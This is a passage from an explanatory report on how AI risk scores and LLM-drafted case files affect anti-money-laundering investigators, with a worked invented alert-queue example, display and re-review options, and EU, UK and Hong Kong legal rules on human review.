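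Two other published systems gave similar results in smaller tests. One writes a report on each possible cyberattack that a detector flags. When Chaughule and colleagues gave it 8 malicious and 18 harmless cases, it described all 26 as attacks. The other grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, but a fixed rule converts every grade into the same label. These tests used Llama 8B rather than the systems' original models, which may have done better.

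### Newer models and evidence-linked files

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and most of the versions in the audit are small. Newer models may follow a wrong score less often when the facts are readable, as Llama 70B did. They would still have trouble with anonymous features, because those contain little that any model can interpret.

Newer models still make many mistakes in money-laundering investigations. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the December 2026 results of L1 AML Bench, in which Bretton AI tested 14 models on 79 cases. To pass, a model had to make the right escalation decision and produce an accurate record that a bank could defend. Gemini 4 Argon passed 43% of its investigations, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra 34%. There were 24 cases that no model passed, and the average pass rate fell to 13% when a case involved ten or more counterparties.

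The models matched human analysts' decisions in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of all attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So in more than half of the attempts that reached the analysts' decision, the reasoning or documentation fell short. An investigator who checks only whether she agrees with a draft's conclusion would miss these failures. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, so it is especially important to check the alerts that a model recommends closing.

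Bretton AI sells this kind of service to banks, so it has an interest in how people see the results, although they do not make a strong case for using a model alone. Another company, Cove Labs, tested models from four leading AI providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and even the best model got about one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). Neither account shows how much a visible risk score contributed to the errors.

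*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system meant to make drafts easier to check. The language model must link each important claim to a particular record, and list the evidence against its conclusion and the evidence that is missing. For the café, the draft would have to cite the council's letter if the system had retrieved it. This could make the draft less one-sided than an explanation that gives only the reasons for suspicion.

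The system then changes a fact, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly. On artificial data, 98% of citations were valid, but the system scored 0.88 for evidence support and 0.76 for this last check. A genuine citation may not support the claim attached to it, as with the inapplicable clauses in the Bitcoin audit.

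The records that Torres and colleagues allow the language model to use include risk scores and past cases with their dispositions, which earlier scores may have influenced. A bank that adopted the design could use the same kind of check to test for a score effect, by changing only the score and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

Banks also have to decide which drafts people should review. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested models on alerts triggered when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. The models created far less work for second-level reviewers than a fixed rule, but they cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated. The paper therefore recommends that people review the alerts a model clears, not the ones it escalates. Bono's experiment with security analysts suggests that this review works better if the reviewers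 cannot see the model's verdict.

### Whether drafts sway investigators

None of this work measures how an AI-drafted file affects a money-laundering investigator's decision. L1 AML Bench compares models with analysts. FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* describes a similar comparison at Alviere, a financial company, which ran an agent on alerts its analysts had already decided. The agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed as genuine and recommended closing 98% of those they had judged false. If the analysts and the agent received the same risk score, the score could explain some of that agreement.

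The closest evidence is still Bono's trial, in which security analysts missed more malicious emails when they saw an AI's mistaken verdict. A case file could have a larger effect because it contains selected evidence as well as a suggested answer, but the effect could be smaller if the file links to records and the investigator opens them.

A draft can also lead an investigator to count the score twice. If the model that wrote the draft always follows the score, its recommendation gives her no new information once she has seen the score, so it should not make her more suspicious.

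A bank could test the file's influence directly. For each alert in a sample, an agent would prepare one file with access to the score and one without. The bank would then give each investigator one of the two at random and hide the score from all of them. Any consistent difference in dispositions between the two kinds of file would have to come from what the agent collected and wrote. Since a second file costs little to prepare, the bank could run the agent on thousands of alerts first and give investigators only those where the two files differ.

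## One alert queue worked through under different displays

This example is invented, because no real bank knows the right decision on every alert in its queue. A bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are reportable. Its model gives a high score to 80% of the reportable alerts and 20% of the innocent ones. So about 17% of the high-scoring alerts are reportable, as in the café example, compared with 1.3% of the rest.

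When investigators cannot see the score, they escalate 80% of the reportable alerts and 10% of the innocent ones, whether the score is high or low. When they can see a high score, they escalate 90% of the reportable alerts and 20% of the innocent ones. When they can see a low score, they escalate 40% of the reportable alerts and 4% of the innocent ones.

| Alerts | Number | Escalated, score hidden | Escalated, score shown |
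|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable, high score | 400 | 320 | 360 |
| Reportable, low score | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Innocent, high score | 1,900 | 190 | 380 |
| Innocent, low score | 7,600 | 760 | 304 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,350 | 1,084 |

Investigators catch 400 of the 500 cases under both displays. With the score shown, they make 684 needless escalations instead of 950. A manager comparing these totals would choose to show the score, and would be right as long as the queue stayed like this.

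Showing the score changes which cases investigators miss, but the total stays at 100. Missed high-scoring cases fall from 80 to 40, while missed low-scoring cases rise from 20 to 60. This shift doesn't have to involve anchoring, since only one in 77 low-scoring alerts is reportable.

The example probably makes hiding the score look better than it is. It assumes that investigators who can't see the score catch low-scoring cases as easily as high-scoring ones, but the facts that keep a score low may also make an alert look harmless to them.

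### When the model starts to miss more

Suppose launderers adapt until half of the reportable alerts score low. Investigators who can't see the score still catch 400. Those who can see it catch 90% of the 250 high-scoring cases and 40% of the 250 low-scoring ones, or 325 in total. If *m* is the share of reportable alerts that score low:

share caught with the score shown = 0.9 × (1 − m) + 0.4 × m = 0.9 − 0.5m

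At the original 20%, this gives 80%, the same as with the score hidden. The bank missed 25 more cases for every 10 points added to *m* above that.

Showing the score still prevents 266 needless escalations, but the bank now misses 75 more cases. Few banks would accept missing one more case to avoid about 3.5 needless escalations. If a bank considers a missed case as bad as 20 needless escalations, showing the score stops being worthwhile once *m* passes about 25%.

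The bank has a person review alerts partly so that a launderer has to get past two checks. The chance of getting past both is:

chance of a low score × chance that the investigator closes a reportable alert with a low score

With the score hidden, the chance of getting past both the model and the investigator is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% before the shift and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% after it. With the score shown, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% before and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% after. Showing the score makes someone who gets past the model three times as likely to get past the investigator, because the investigator's errors now depend on the model's. A bank that multiplies the two separate miss rates will therefore overestimate its security.

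A new product, a different mix of customers or a software fault could cause the same shift without any launderer adapting. The invented investigators cope less well with scores that are too low than the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. They miss 60% of low-scoring cases with the score shown and 20% with it hidden. These rates are closer to those of the security analysts, who missed 46% and 17% of wrongly cleared emails.

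Experience may not correct the problem, because investigators notice some of the model's mistakes more easily than others. An investigator who finds nothing wrong with a high-scoring alert can see that the score may have been wrong. If she wrongly closes a low-scoring alert, she usually doesn't find out. She therefore learns to doubt high scores much faster than low ones.

### Records that make the model look better

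The bank could check its model by measuring the share of confirmed cases that had a high score. After the shift, the true share among all reportable alerts is 50%. Among those that investigators catch with the score shown, it is 225 of 325, or 69%. With the score hidden, it is 200 of 400, which matches the true share.

The bank would get some warning, because the figure with the score shown fell from 90% before the shift to 69% after it. But 69% still makes the model look much better than it is.

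The errors matter more if the bank retrains its model on these dispositions. Suppose a senior team later clears every innocent alert that investigators escalated, so the only wrong records are reportable alerts that investigators closed. The table shows the share of alerts in each group that are reportable and the share the bank records as reportable.

| After the shift | True share | Recorded, score hidden | Recorded, score shown |
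|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring alerts (2,150) | 11.6% | 9.3% | 10.5% |
| Low-scoring alerts (7,850) | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| High-scoring rate ÷ low-scoring rate | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

When the score is hidden, investigators miss a fifth of the reportable cases in each group, so the recorded ratio between the groups is still right. When they can see the score, high-scoring alerts appear eight times as likely to be reportable as low-scoring ones, more than twice the true ratio. The training data then also include 150 reportable cases with low scores labelled as harmless.

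A model trained on these records may give similar alerts even lower scores, and each round of training could make the next set of records worse. If the share of reportable alerts with low scores rose to 60%, investigators who could see the score would catch only 300 cases. High-scoring alerts would make up 60% of those cases but only 40% of all reportable alerts.

Retraining could also help. The training data will also include the 100 low-scoring cases that investigators caught, up from 40 before the shift, and the new model may learn the new pattern from them. Which effect is larger depends on how closely the missed cases resemble the caught ones.

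Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe this cycle in data labelling, where people correct an AI's suggestions and their answers train the next AI. They cite Fort and Sagot, who found that people make more systematic errors when they correct a machine's labels than when they label data alone. Random errors tend to average out in training, but a model can learn systematic ones. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate the quality of their labels when they all saw the same suggestions. A bank has the same problem when two investigators review an alert and both can see the score. Beck and colleagues did not retrain a model, so their experiment does not show how fast such errors build up.

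### Rare cases and inflated scores

Scores can also influence how people judge cases before they see any advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to decide from ten common symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease. The instructions described dengue as very rare and mentioned only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each participant used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and one trained on data that were about 90% dengue.

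Advice from the balanced tool reduced the odds of answering dengue rather than a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed tool raised them by more than half. As the session went on, people using the skewed tool also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing the advice for that patient.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten and colleagues initially found little of it for dengue, because participants chose dengue less often than a cold. But the initial odds were about 63 dengue answers for every 100 cold answers, which is very high for a disease with six local cases on a continent.

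Participants also ignored much of the skewed tool's good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. Their distrust was reasonable, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of each tool's advice was wrong. The participants were not doctors, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. Still, a tool that overstates a rare danger may increase false alarms and make people distrust it even when it is right.

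Risk scores can overstate a rare danger in the same way. The bank's developers might train their model on equal numbers of reportable and innocent alerts to give it enough reportable examples. A high score with a likelihood ratio of 4 then means an 80% chance that an alert is reportable in that sample, but only a 17% chance in the real queue. If nobody adjusts the score, an investigator who sees "80%" on her screen starts with an estimate almost five times too high.

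The bank could instead display "about 17 in 100 alerts with this score are reportable". Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which grids of small icons reduced base-rate neglect in medical decisions. But the bank would have to estimate that figure from alerts that people had judged without seeing the score. Otherwise, the display would repeat the errors in the bank's records.

### The effort of disagreeing

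In the example, investigators escalate 40% of the reportable alerts with low scores. That share may depend on how much work an escalation takes.

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company emissions reports. Everyone could mark a figure as wrong, but half also had to type in the right one. That half marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the AI's errors.

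Participants who faced the extra work also made fewer needless corrections, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for differences between participants found no effect. The extra work seems to have made people disagree less often, whether or not they would have been right to disagree.

For a bank, fewer needless escalations may not make up for more missed cases. Suppose a longer form leads investigators to escalate a quarter fewer of both the reportable and the innocent low-scoring alerts. They then make 76 fewer needless escalations and miss 10 more cases. After the shift, they miss 25 more cases for the same reduction in needless escalations. The bank could have the team that prepares the report fill in the long form instead.

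Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The type of error mattered much more, with participants catching 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. An investigator who checks a score or a draft against the file may likewise notice a wrong amount but miss a misreading of what the payments mean. However, the participants were online workers with little reason to know emissions rules, and trained investigators should do better on their own subject.

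### Exact scores and coarse bands

A bank that shows the score has to choose between the exact score and a band such as "high" or "low". Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that a band can lead to better decisions if its cut-off is in the right place, even though the exact score contains more information. This is possible because people, unlike perfect reasoners, can do worse when given more information.

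The participants were 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After a practice round, each decided on 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five displays, and earned a small bonus for every right answer. The AI estimated the chance that an applicant would repay on time. The displays showed no estimate, the exact estimate, or only whether the estimate was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

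| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

The cut-off at 50 beat the exact estimate by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. Specialists were also about 7% faster with it. The exact estimate's gain over no AI was not statistically significant, and the other two cut-offs were no better than no AI.

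A band helps by grouping cases that a person would misjudge with cases that she would judge correctly. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, but the specialist is doubtful and gives her own reading too much weight. She refuses the loan if she sees the exact figure. But if she sees only "above 50", she treats the applicant like the average of everyone above 50, many of whom are safe, and approves the loan. For an applicant at 95%, the band is less reassuring than the exact figure, but she would probably have approved that loan anyway.

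Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory puts the cut-off close to the point where someone who had only the AI's estimate would change her decision. In the experiment this was 50%, because a wrong approval cost as much as a wrong refusal. A bank loses more from a missed case than from a needless escalation. If a missed case is as bad as *c* needless escalations, the same rule gives:

cut-off = 1 ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 20, the bank should label an alert "high" if its chance of being reportable is above about 5%. A cut-off of 50% would leave most reportable alerts labelled "low".

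The result may not carry over to a bank's investigators. The AI in the experiment had all the information the specialists had and would have been right 82% of the time on its own, so anything that made them follow it more closely was likely to help. A bank's investigator, however, may find evidence the model has never seen, such as the council's letter. The theory can cover reviewers who know things the AI doesn't, but only under further conditions, and the experiment did not test such reviewers.

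Bands also work by making people follow the model more closely, which helps only while the model is good. After the shift, a well-placed band could do more harm than an exact score that investigators partly ignore.

A band may also look like an instruction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake when they have a recommendation. A "low" label could likewise protect an investigator from blame for closing an alert. A frequency such as "1 in 77" offers less protection than a label that sounds like advice, though neither study tested this.

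When Dreyfuss and Hoong later offered the 149 loan specialists a choice, only 69 chose the exact estimate, while 45 preferred a band and 35 wanted no AI.

### Keeping the score from the first review

If only planners see the score, the results in the example are the same as with the hidden display. Investigators catch 400 cases both before and after the shift, with 950 needless escalations. The bank can still use the score to decide what to review first. Before the shift, the 2,300 high-scoring alerts contain 320 of the 400 cases, so investigators find four-fifths of them in the first 23% of the work. After the shift, they find only half in the high-scoring group but catch the rest later, so the model's mistakes delay reports instead of preventing them. This works only if the order of the queue doesn't reveal the score to investigators.

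Another display shows the score after the investigator has recorded a first judgement. If she rarely changes her mind, as the veterinary radiologists rarely did, the results will be close to those of the hidden display. Dreyfuss and Hoong also found no systematic difference between showing the AI's signal before the loan application and showing it after, although the signal came first in only about a tenth of decisions.

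The bank could make better use of the score by sending high-scoring alerts that the first investigator closed to a colleague who sees neither the score nor the first verdict. The example has 1,790 such alerts, 80 of them reportable. If the colleague is as accurate as the first investigator and their mistakes are independent, she catches 64 more cases and makes 171 more needless escalations. The total caught rises to 464 cases, and it is still 440 after the shift.

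Those figures are probably too high, because cases that one investigator missed are likely to be hard for the next one too. But a second review that can only add escalations cannot reduce the number of cases caught, regardless of how the model changes. It does increase the number of reviews by about 18%.

### Random alerts and blind re-review

The bank in the example can calculate its errors only because the example supplies the right answers. A real bank needs a sample of alerts whose verdicts the score has not influenced. It could choose a tenth of its alerts at random, hide their scores and mix them unmarked into the ordinary queue. The investigators handling that queue must not see scores on the other alerts either, because a missing score would reveal the test. To arrange this, the bank could have some teams work with scores and others without, and send each a random share of the alerts.

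After the shift, investigators would catch about 40 cases among 1,000 such alerts, and half of them would have a high score. Among cases from teams that see the score, the share is 69%. The difference of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so even this small sample would probably be enough to detect the problem. Hiding the scores for these alerts would lead to about 27 more needless escalations than showing them.

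In a blind re-review, a reviewer checks closed alerts without seeing the score or the first disposition. After the shift, investigators who can see the score close 7,446 low-scoring alerts, of which 150 are reportable. If the bank re-reviews a random 2,000 of them, the sample will contain about 40 reportable alerts, and reviewers who catch 80% of those will find 32.

Each alert in the sample represents about 3.7 closed alerts, so those 32 cases imply about 120 across the whole group. If the bank adds these 120 to the 100 low-scoring cases that investigators caught the first time, the share of known cases with a high score falls from 69% to 51%, almost exactly the true figure. The bank could also weight each re-reviewed alert by the same 3.7 when it retrains its model.

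At the rates in the example, the reviewers would also flag 196 innocent alerts among the 2,000, so the bank needs a second stage to separate these from the 32 real cases. As with checks on automatic closures, the bank should also mix in other alerts, such as those that scored high or that investigators escalated.

Even reviewers who aren't shown the scores during the test may have learned to favor the same signals as the model after years of working with scores. To check for this, a bank could include some reviewers who have never seen the scores and compare their findings with those of the others.

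| Display or check | Benefit | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Most information, and can show that a case is borderline | Easy to misread or overweight | Mixed results for fraud analysts, and no significant gain for loan specialists |
| Coarse band | Quick to use; 684 needless escalations in the example | Cases caught fall from 400 to 325 after the shift | One good experiment, in which only one of three cut-offs helped |
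| Score after a first judgement | Leaves a record of what the investigator thought unaided | People may ignore good advice | Mixed medical trials |
| Score for planners only | Finds likely cases sooner; 400 caught before and after the shift | 266 more needless escalations than with the score shown | Bank interviews, but no trial comparing dispositions |
| Random alerts and blind re-review | Reveal missed cases and correct the records | Extra reviews and a second stage to settle disagreements | Sound statistics, but no trial in a money-laundering team |

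A bank can combine these approaches. If it hides scores from investigators, it still needs blind re-review, because investigators in the example miss a fifth of the cases even when they can't see scores. If it shows scores, it needs the random alerts even more, because its ordinary records will understate the damage when the model gets worse.

### What Amsterdam told its benefit investigators

Benefit offices also use models to choose whom to investigate, and must also decide whether to tell staff why a case reached them. In 2023, Amsterdam tried such a model, Smart Check, on welfare applications. According to the official Dutch entry on the system, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model labelled an application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked whether each labelled application really deserved an investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated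 it and gave advice, and a third, from another department, made the final decision.

The first employee must have known about the label, because her job was to check it. The city wrote work instructions to counter automation bias and trained staff to use the model's information. The Algorithm Register does not state whether the second and third employees knew that a model had started the process. They may have been able to guess, since labelled applications went straight to enforcement, while other applications went there only if an ordinary caseworker referred them.

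A caseworker also reviewed each application that the model scored, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), so the city could compare the two on nearly 1,600 applications. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. It was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city stopped the pilot that November. The comparison would be less reliable if the caseworkers could see the label, and neither account makes clear whether they could.

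In earlier internal tests, the model had seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such data can pass on past mistakes. The records also covered only people staff had chosen to investigate. This may explain part of the gap between the tests and the pilot, though changes in who applied could also have contributed.

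The register entry does not mention investigating a random group of unlabelled applications. Such a group could have shown what the model and the caseworkers both missed, but it would have exposed more innocent people to scrutiny. Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model. More than half of the city's investigations of applications already find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center article. A bank, by contrast, can re-read a customer's file without the customer noticing. A benefits office could limit its random checks to documents it already holds, and contact an applicant only if a reviewer who does not know the label finds a specific reason to.

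## When the law treats a score as the decision

EU law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. A 2023 case about credit scores makes it less certain that having an investigator review each alert takes a bank's decisions outside this rule.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden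 asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. Arguably, SCHUFA's automated score was not a decision and the lender's refusal was not solely automated, so Article 22 covered neither. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

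The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. As evidence of the score's effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It also wanted to avoid a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The lender, meanwhile, generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

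Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met that last condition.

### From a credit agency to an investigator

Suppose an investigator escalates nearly every alert that scores above 90, and the bank then closes those customers' accounts. The ruling does not establish that the score made the decision in such a case.

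The court's worry about a gap depended on SCHUFA and the lender being separate organisations. A bank that both scores and investigates its customers holds all the information and cannot send them elsewhere for an explanation. A bank that buys its scores from a supplier is more like OQ's lender. Knowledge can also be missing within one organisation. At the European bank, investigators saw the score and were responsible for closing alerts, but only the developers understood the model.

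Escalating an alert also affects the customer less directly. It may change nothing for her, whereas losing her bank account clearly affects her. Article 22 therefore fits the decision about the account better than the investigator's decision on the alert.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly" and did not examine how any loan officer had reached a decision. Frequent agreement between scores and decisions would not prove that the decisions drew strongly on the scores. In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, investigators who could see the scores closed 96% of the low-scoring alerts, which might count as "almost all cases". But they closed 89% of the same alerts when they could not see the scores, because most of those alerts were harmless.

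Article 22 also protects only the person being scored. A launderer whose alert an investigator wrongly closes has no reason to complain. The main danger in the invented queue was the extra missed cases, which all had low scores, and a rule that depends on customer complaints would do little to prevent them.

### Who has to guard against automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on it, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some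 exceptions, including in law enforcement. The Act does not require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second.

Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to measure it. Awareness may not be enough, since the lawyers in the loaded-dice study proposed longer sentences after rolling higher numbers, even though they believed the numbers were random.

Most bank alert scores fall outside Article 14 because the Act does not treat them as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses.

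| Use of the score | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a person gets a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Judging eligibility for essential public benefits | Yes, in general |
| Estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, for a criminal court | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, if that is the system's main purpose |
| Detecting money laundering at a bank | No, unless the system is also meant to assess creditworthiness |
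| Administrative analysis by the public unit that receives banks' reports | Not under the law-enforcement rules |

The Act's rule on credit scores explicitly exempts fraud detection. The exemption does not cover money-laundering detection, because the Commission does not regard laundering as financial fraud and other EU law already regulates that work. Money-laundering detection usually falls outside the rule anyway, because it does not assess whether someone can repay a loan.

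A fraud score stays outside the credit rule even if a lender later takes its result into account. But a money-laundering system can become high-risk if the bank links it to credit assessment and intends it for both purposes. Adding a human reviewer would not avoid this, because the Commission looks at what a system is for. Splitting the work among several AI agents would not avoid it either, because the Commission would assess their combined purpose.

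These guidelines are still a draft, and *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable for adopting them. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes.

The high-risk rules for the uses in the table were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys or medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without Article 14 applying to it.

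One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary alert scores, because it covers organisations that use any AI system. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, which had been to *ensure* that staff understood AI. A course on automation bias would count towards the duty even if it didn't change how investigators treat a score.

### What the money-laundering regulation requires

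A bank's investigators are more likely to feel the effect of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, most of which applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks make decisions with automated processes or AI, using only the data they collect through customer checks. It then requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to:

- start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer;
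- carry out or refuse a one-off transaction;
- increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

The purpose of the intervention is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.

This list does not include closing an alert or sending a report to the authorities. If the café were in the EU, a person would have to take a meaningful part in any decision to close its account over the deposits. The article does not clearly require a person to take part when software closes the alert and no action is taken on the account. The European bank's auto-close design might therefore satisfy Article 76, although the bank would still have other duties to monitor customers.

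The café's owner could ask the bank to explain a decision about her account, and could challenge it. She would have no such right over a suspicion report, which banks must generally keep secret from the customer. A bank could learn from challenges that some of its scores were too high, but only where the score led to something the customer noticed.

The regulation also covers scores that banks share with each other. Banks may form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers, but they may share AI output only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. A bank that receives such information must assess it before using it in a decision about the customer. This is similar to the SCHUFA problem, except that the score comes from another bank instead of a credit agency.

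Article 76 may also help make some automated decisions lawful under the GDPR, whose Article 22 allows such decisions when EU law authorises them with safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as one purpose such a law could serve. Authorisation may not be enough for every alert system, because the court in OQ's case also required authorised processing to respect the GDPR's general principles.

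### Rules outside the EU

Hong Kong's banking supervisor comes closer to asking for evidence about reviewers. In its 2026 paper on AI and financial crime, it expects banks to be able to explain how they manage over-reliance on a model. A bank that had never measured how closely its investigators follow the score would struggle to explain this convincingly, though the supervisor could also accept training and written procedures.

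Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A visible risk score would usually be a product of profiling, so its influence on the decision is relevant to this test, but the Act does not specify how much influence is too much.

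In the United States, the October 2025 guidance relaxed what banks must write down when they decide not to report. Article 77 of the EU regulation, by contrast, requires banks to record the information they considered and the result, whether or not they sent a report. An American bank could therefore have good investigators but few records to show that they are good.

### Authority or results

Lawyers can read the EU rules in two ways. On one reading, human review counts if the investigator has the authority to reject the score and enough information to know when she should. EU data protection authorities took roughly this view in guidelines they revised in 2018, which call for a reviewer who can change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Article 14 of the AI Act also fits this reading, because it concerns what reviewers are *able* to do. Article 26 adds that organisations must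 choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A bank can arrange all of this in advance, and this reading does not count agreement with the score against the investigator.

On the other reading, the bank must show that the review changes outcomes. SCHUFA argued that its clients were free to decide, but the Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what those clients did when a score was low. Article 76 requires human intervention so that decisions are accurate and appropriate, and an investigator who approves every recommendation, including the wrong ones, does not make decisions more accurate. The court also restated that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles.

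Taken too literally, this reading would reward reviewers for disagreeing with the model. Suppose a model recommends closing 1,000 accounts and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. One reviewer rejects 100 at random, which on average corrects 10 mistakes and overturns 90 good recommendations. Another rejects 60, of which 50 were wrong, and so does the job much better despite having a lower override rate.

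A fairer test is to compare how often reviewers correct a wrong score with how often they reject a right one. Researchers could make this kind of comparison at the Allegheny County hotline because they had worked out which scores were wrong.

The AI Act supports the first reading more than the second. The second has a stronger basis in Article 76, which ties the intervention to the quality of the decision. Neither text sets a minimum rate of corrections, and the SCHUFA ruling did not concern staff reviewing their own employer's scores. A court could still reasonably ask for evidence from a bank whose investigators almost never depart from the score. Authority and information are the minimum, and a bank that can show only those is taking a legal risk.

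### What a bank would need to record

Article 77 already requires EU banks to keep part of the evidence. If an investigator saw a risk score, it was arguably among the "information and circumstances considered", so the bank should store it with her reasons. The records below would help with both readings, though the regulation does not list them in this form.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
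| Who could reject the score, and whose approval they needed | That the reviewer had real authority |
| The score displayed, the model version and the time it appeared | Whether the score could have influenced her |
| The documents she opened before deciding | Whether she looked beyond the score |
| Her first judgement, if the bank asked for one, and her reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | Whether she changed her mind after seeing the score |
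| Blind re-review of a random sample | How often reviewers corrected wrong scores and rejected right ones |

Article 76 concerns decisions about customers, so the bank should include in its re-review accounts that it closed or restricted and customers it turned away, not only cases where it may have missed laundering. If the score was wrong in 5% of these decisions, a sample of 800 would contain about 40 wrong scores. If the original reviewers had corrected 24 of them, the correction rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. That is precise enough to distinguish real review from copying the score, but not to compare individual investigators.

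Banks must keep these files for five years after the customer relationship ends and then delete the personal data, unless another law or an authority requires them to keep it longer. A bank that wants to track its correction rate for longer than that should therefore save the totals separately. It should also treat the log of opened documents with some caution, because investigators who know about the log may open every folder without reading the contents.
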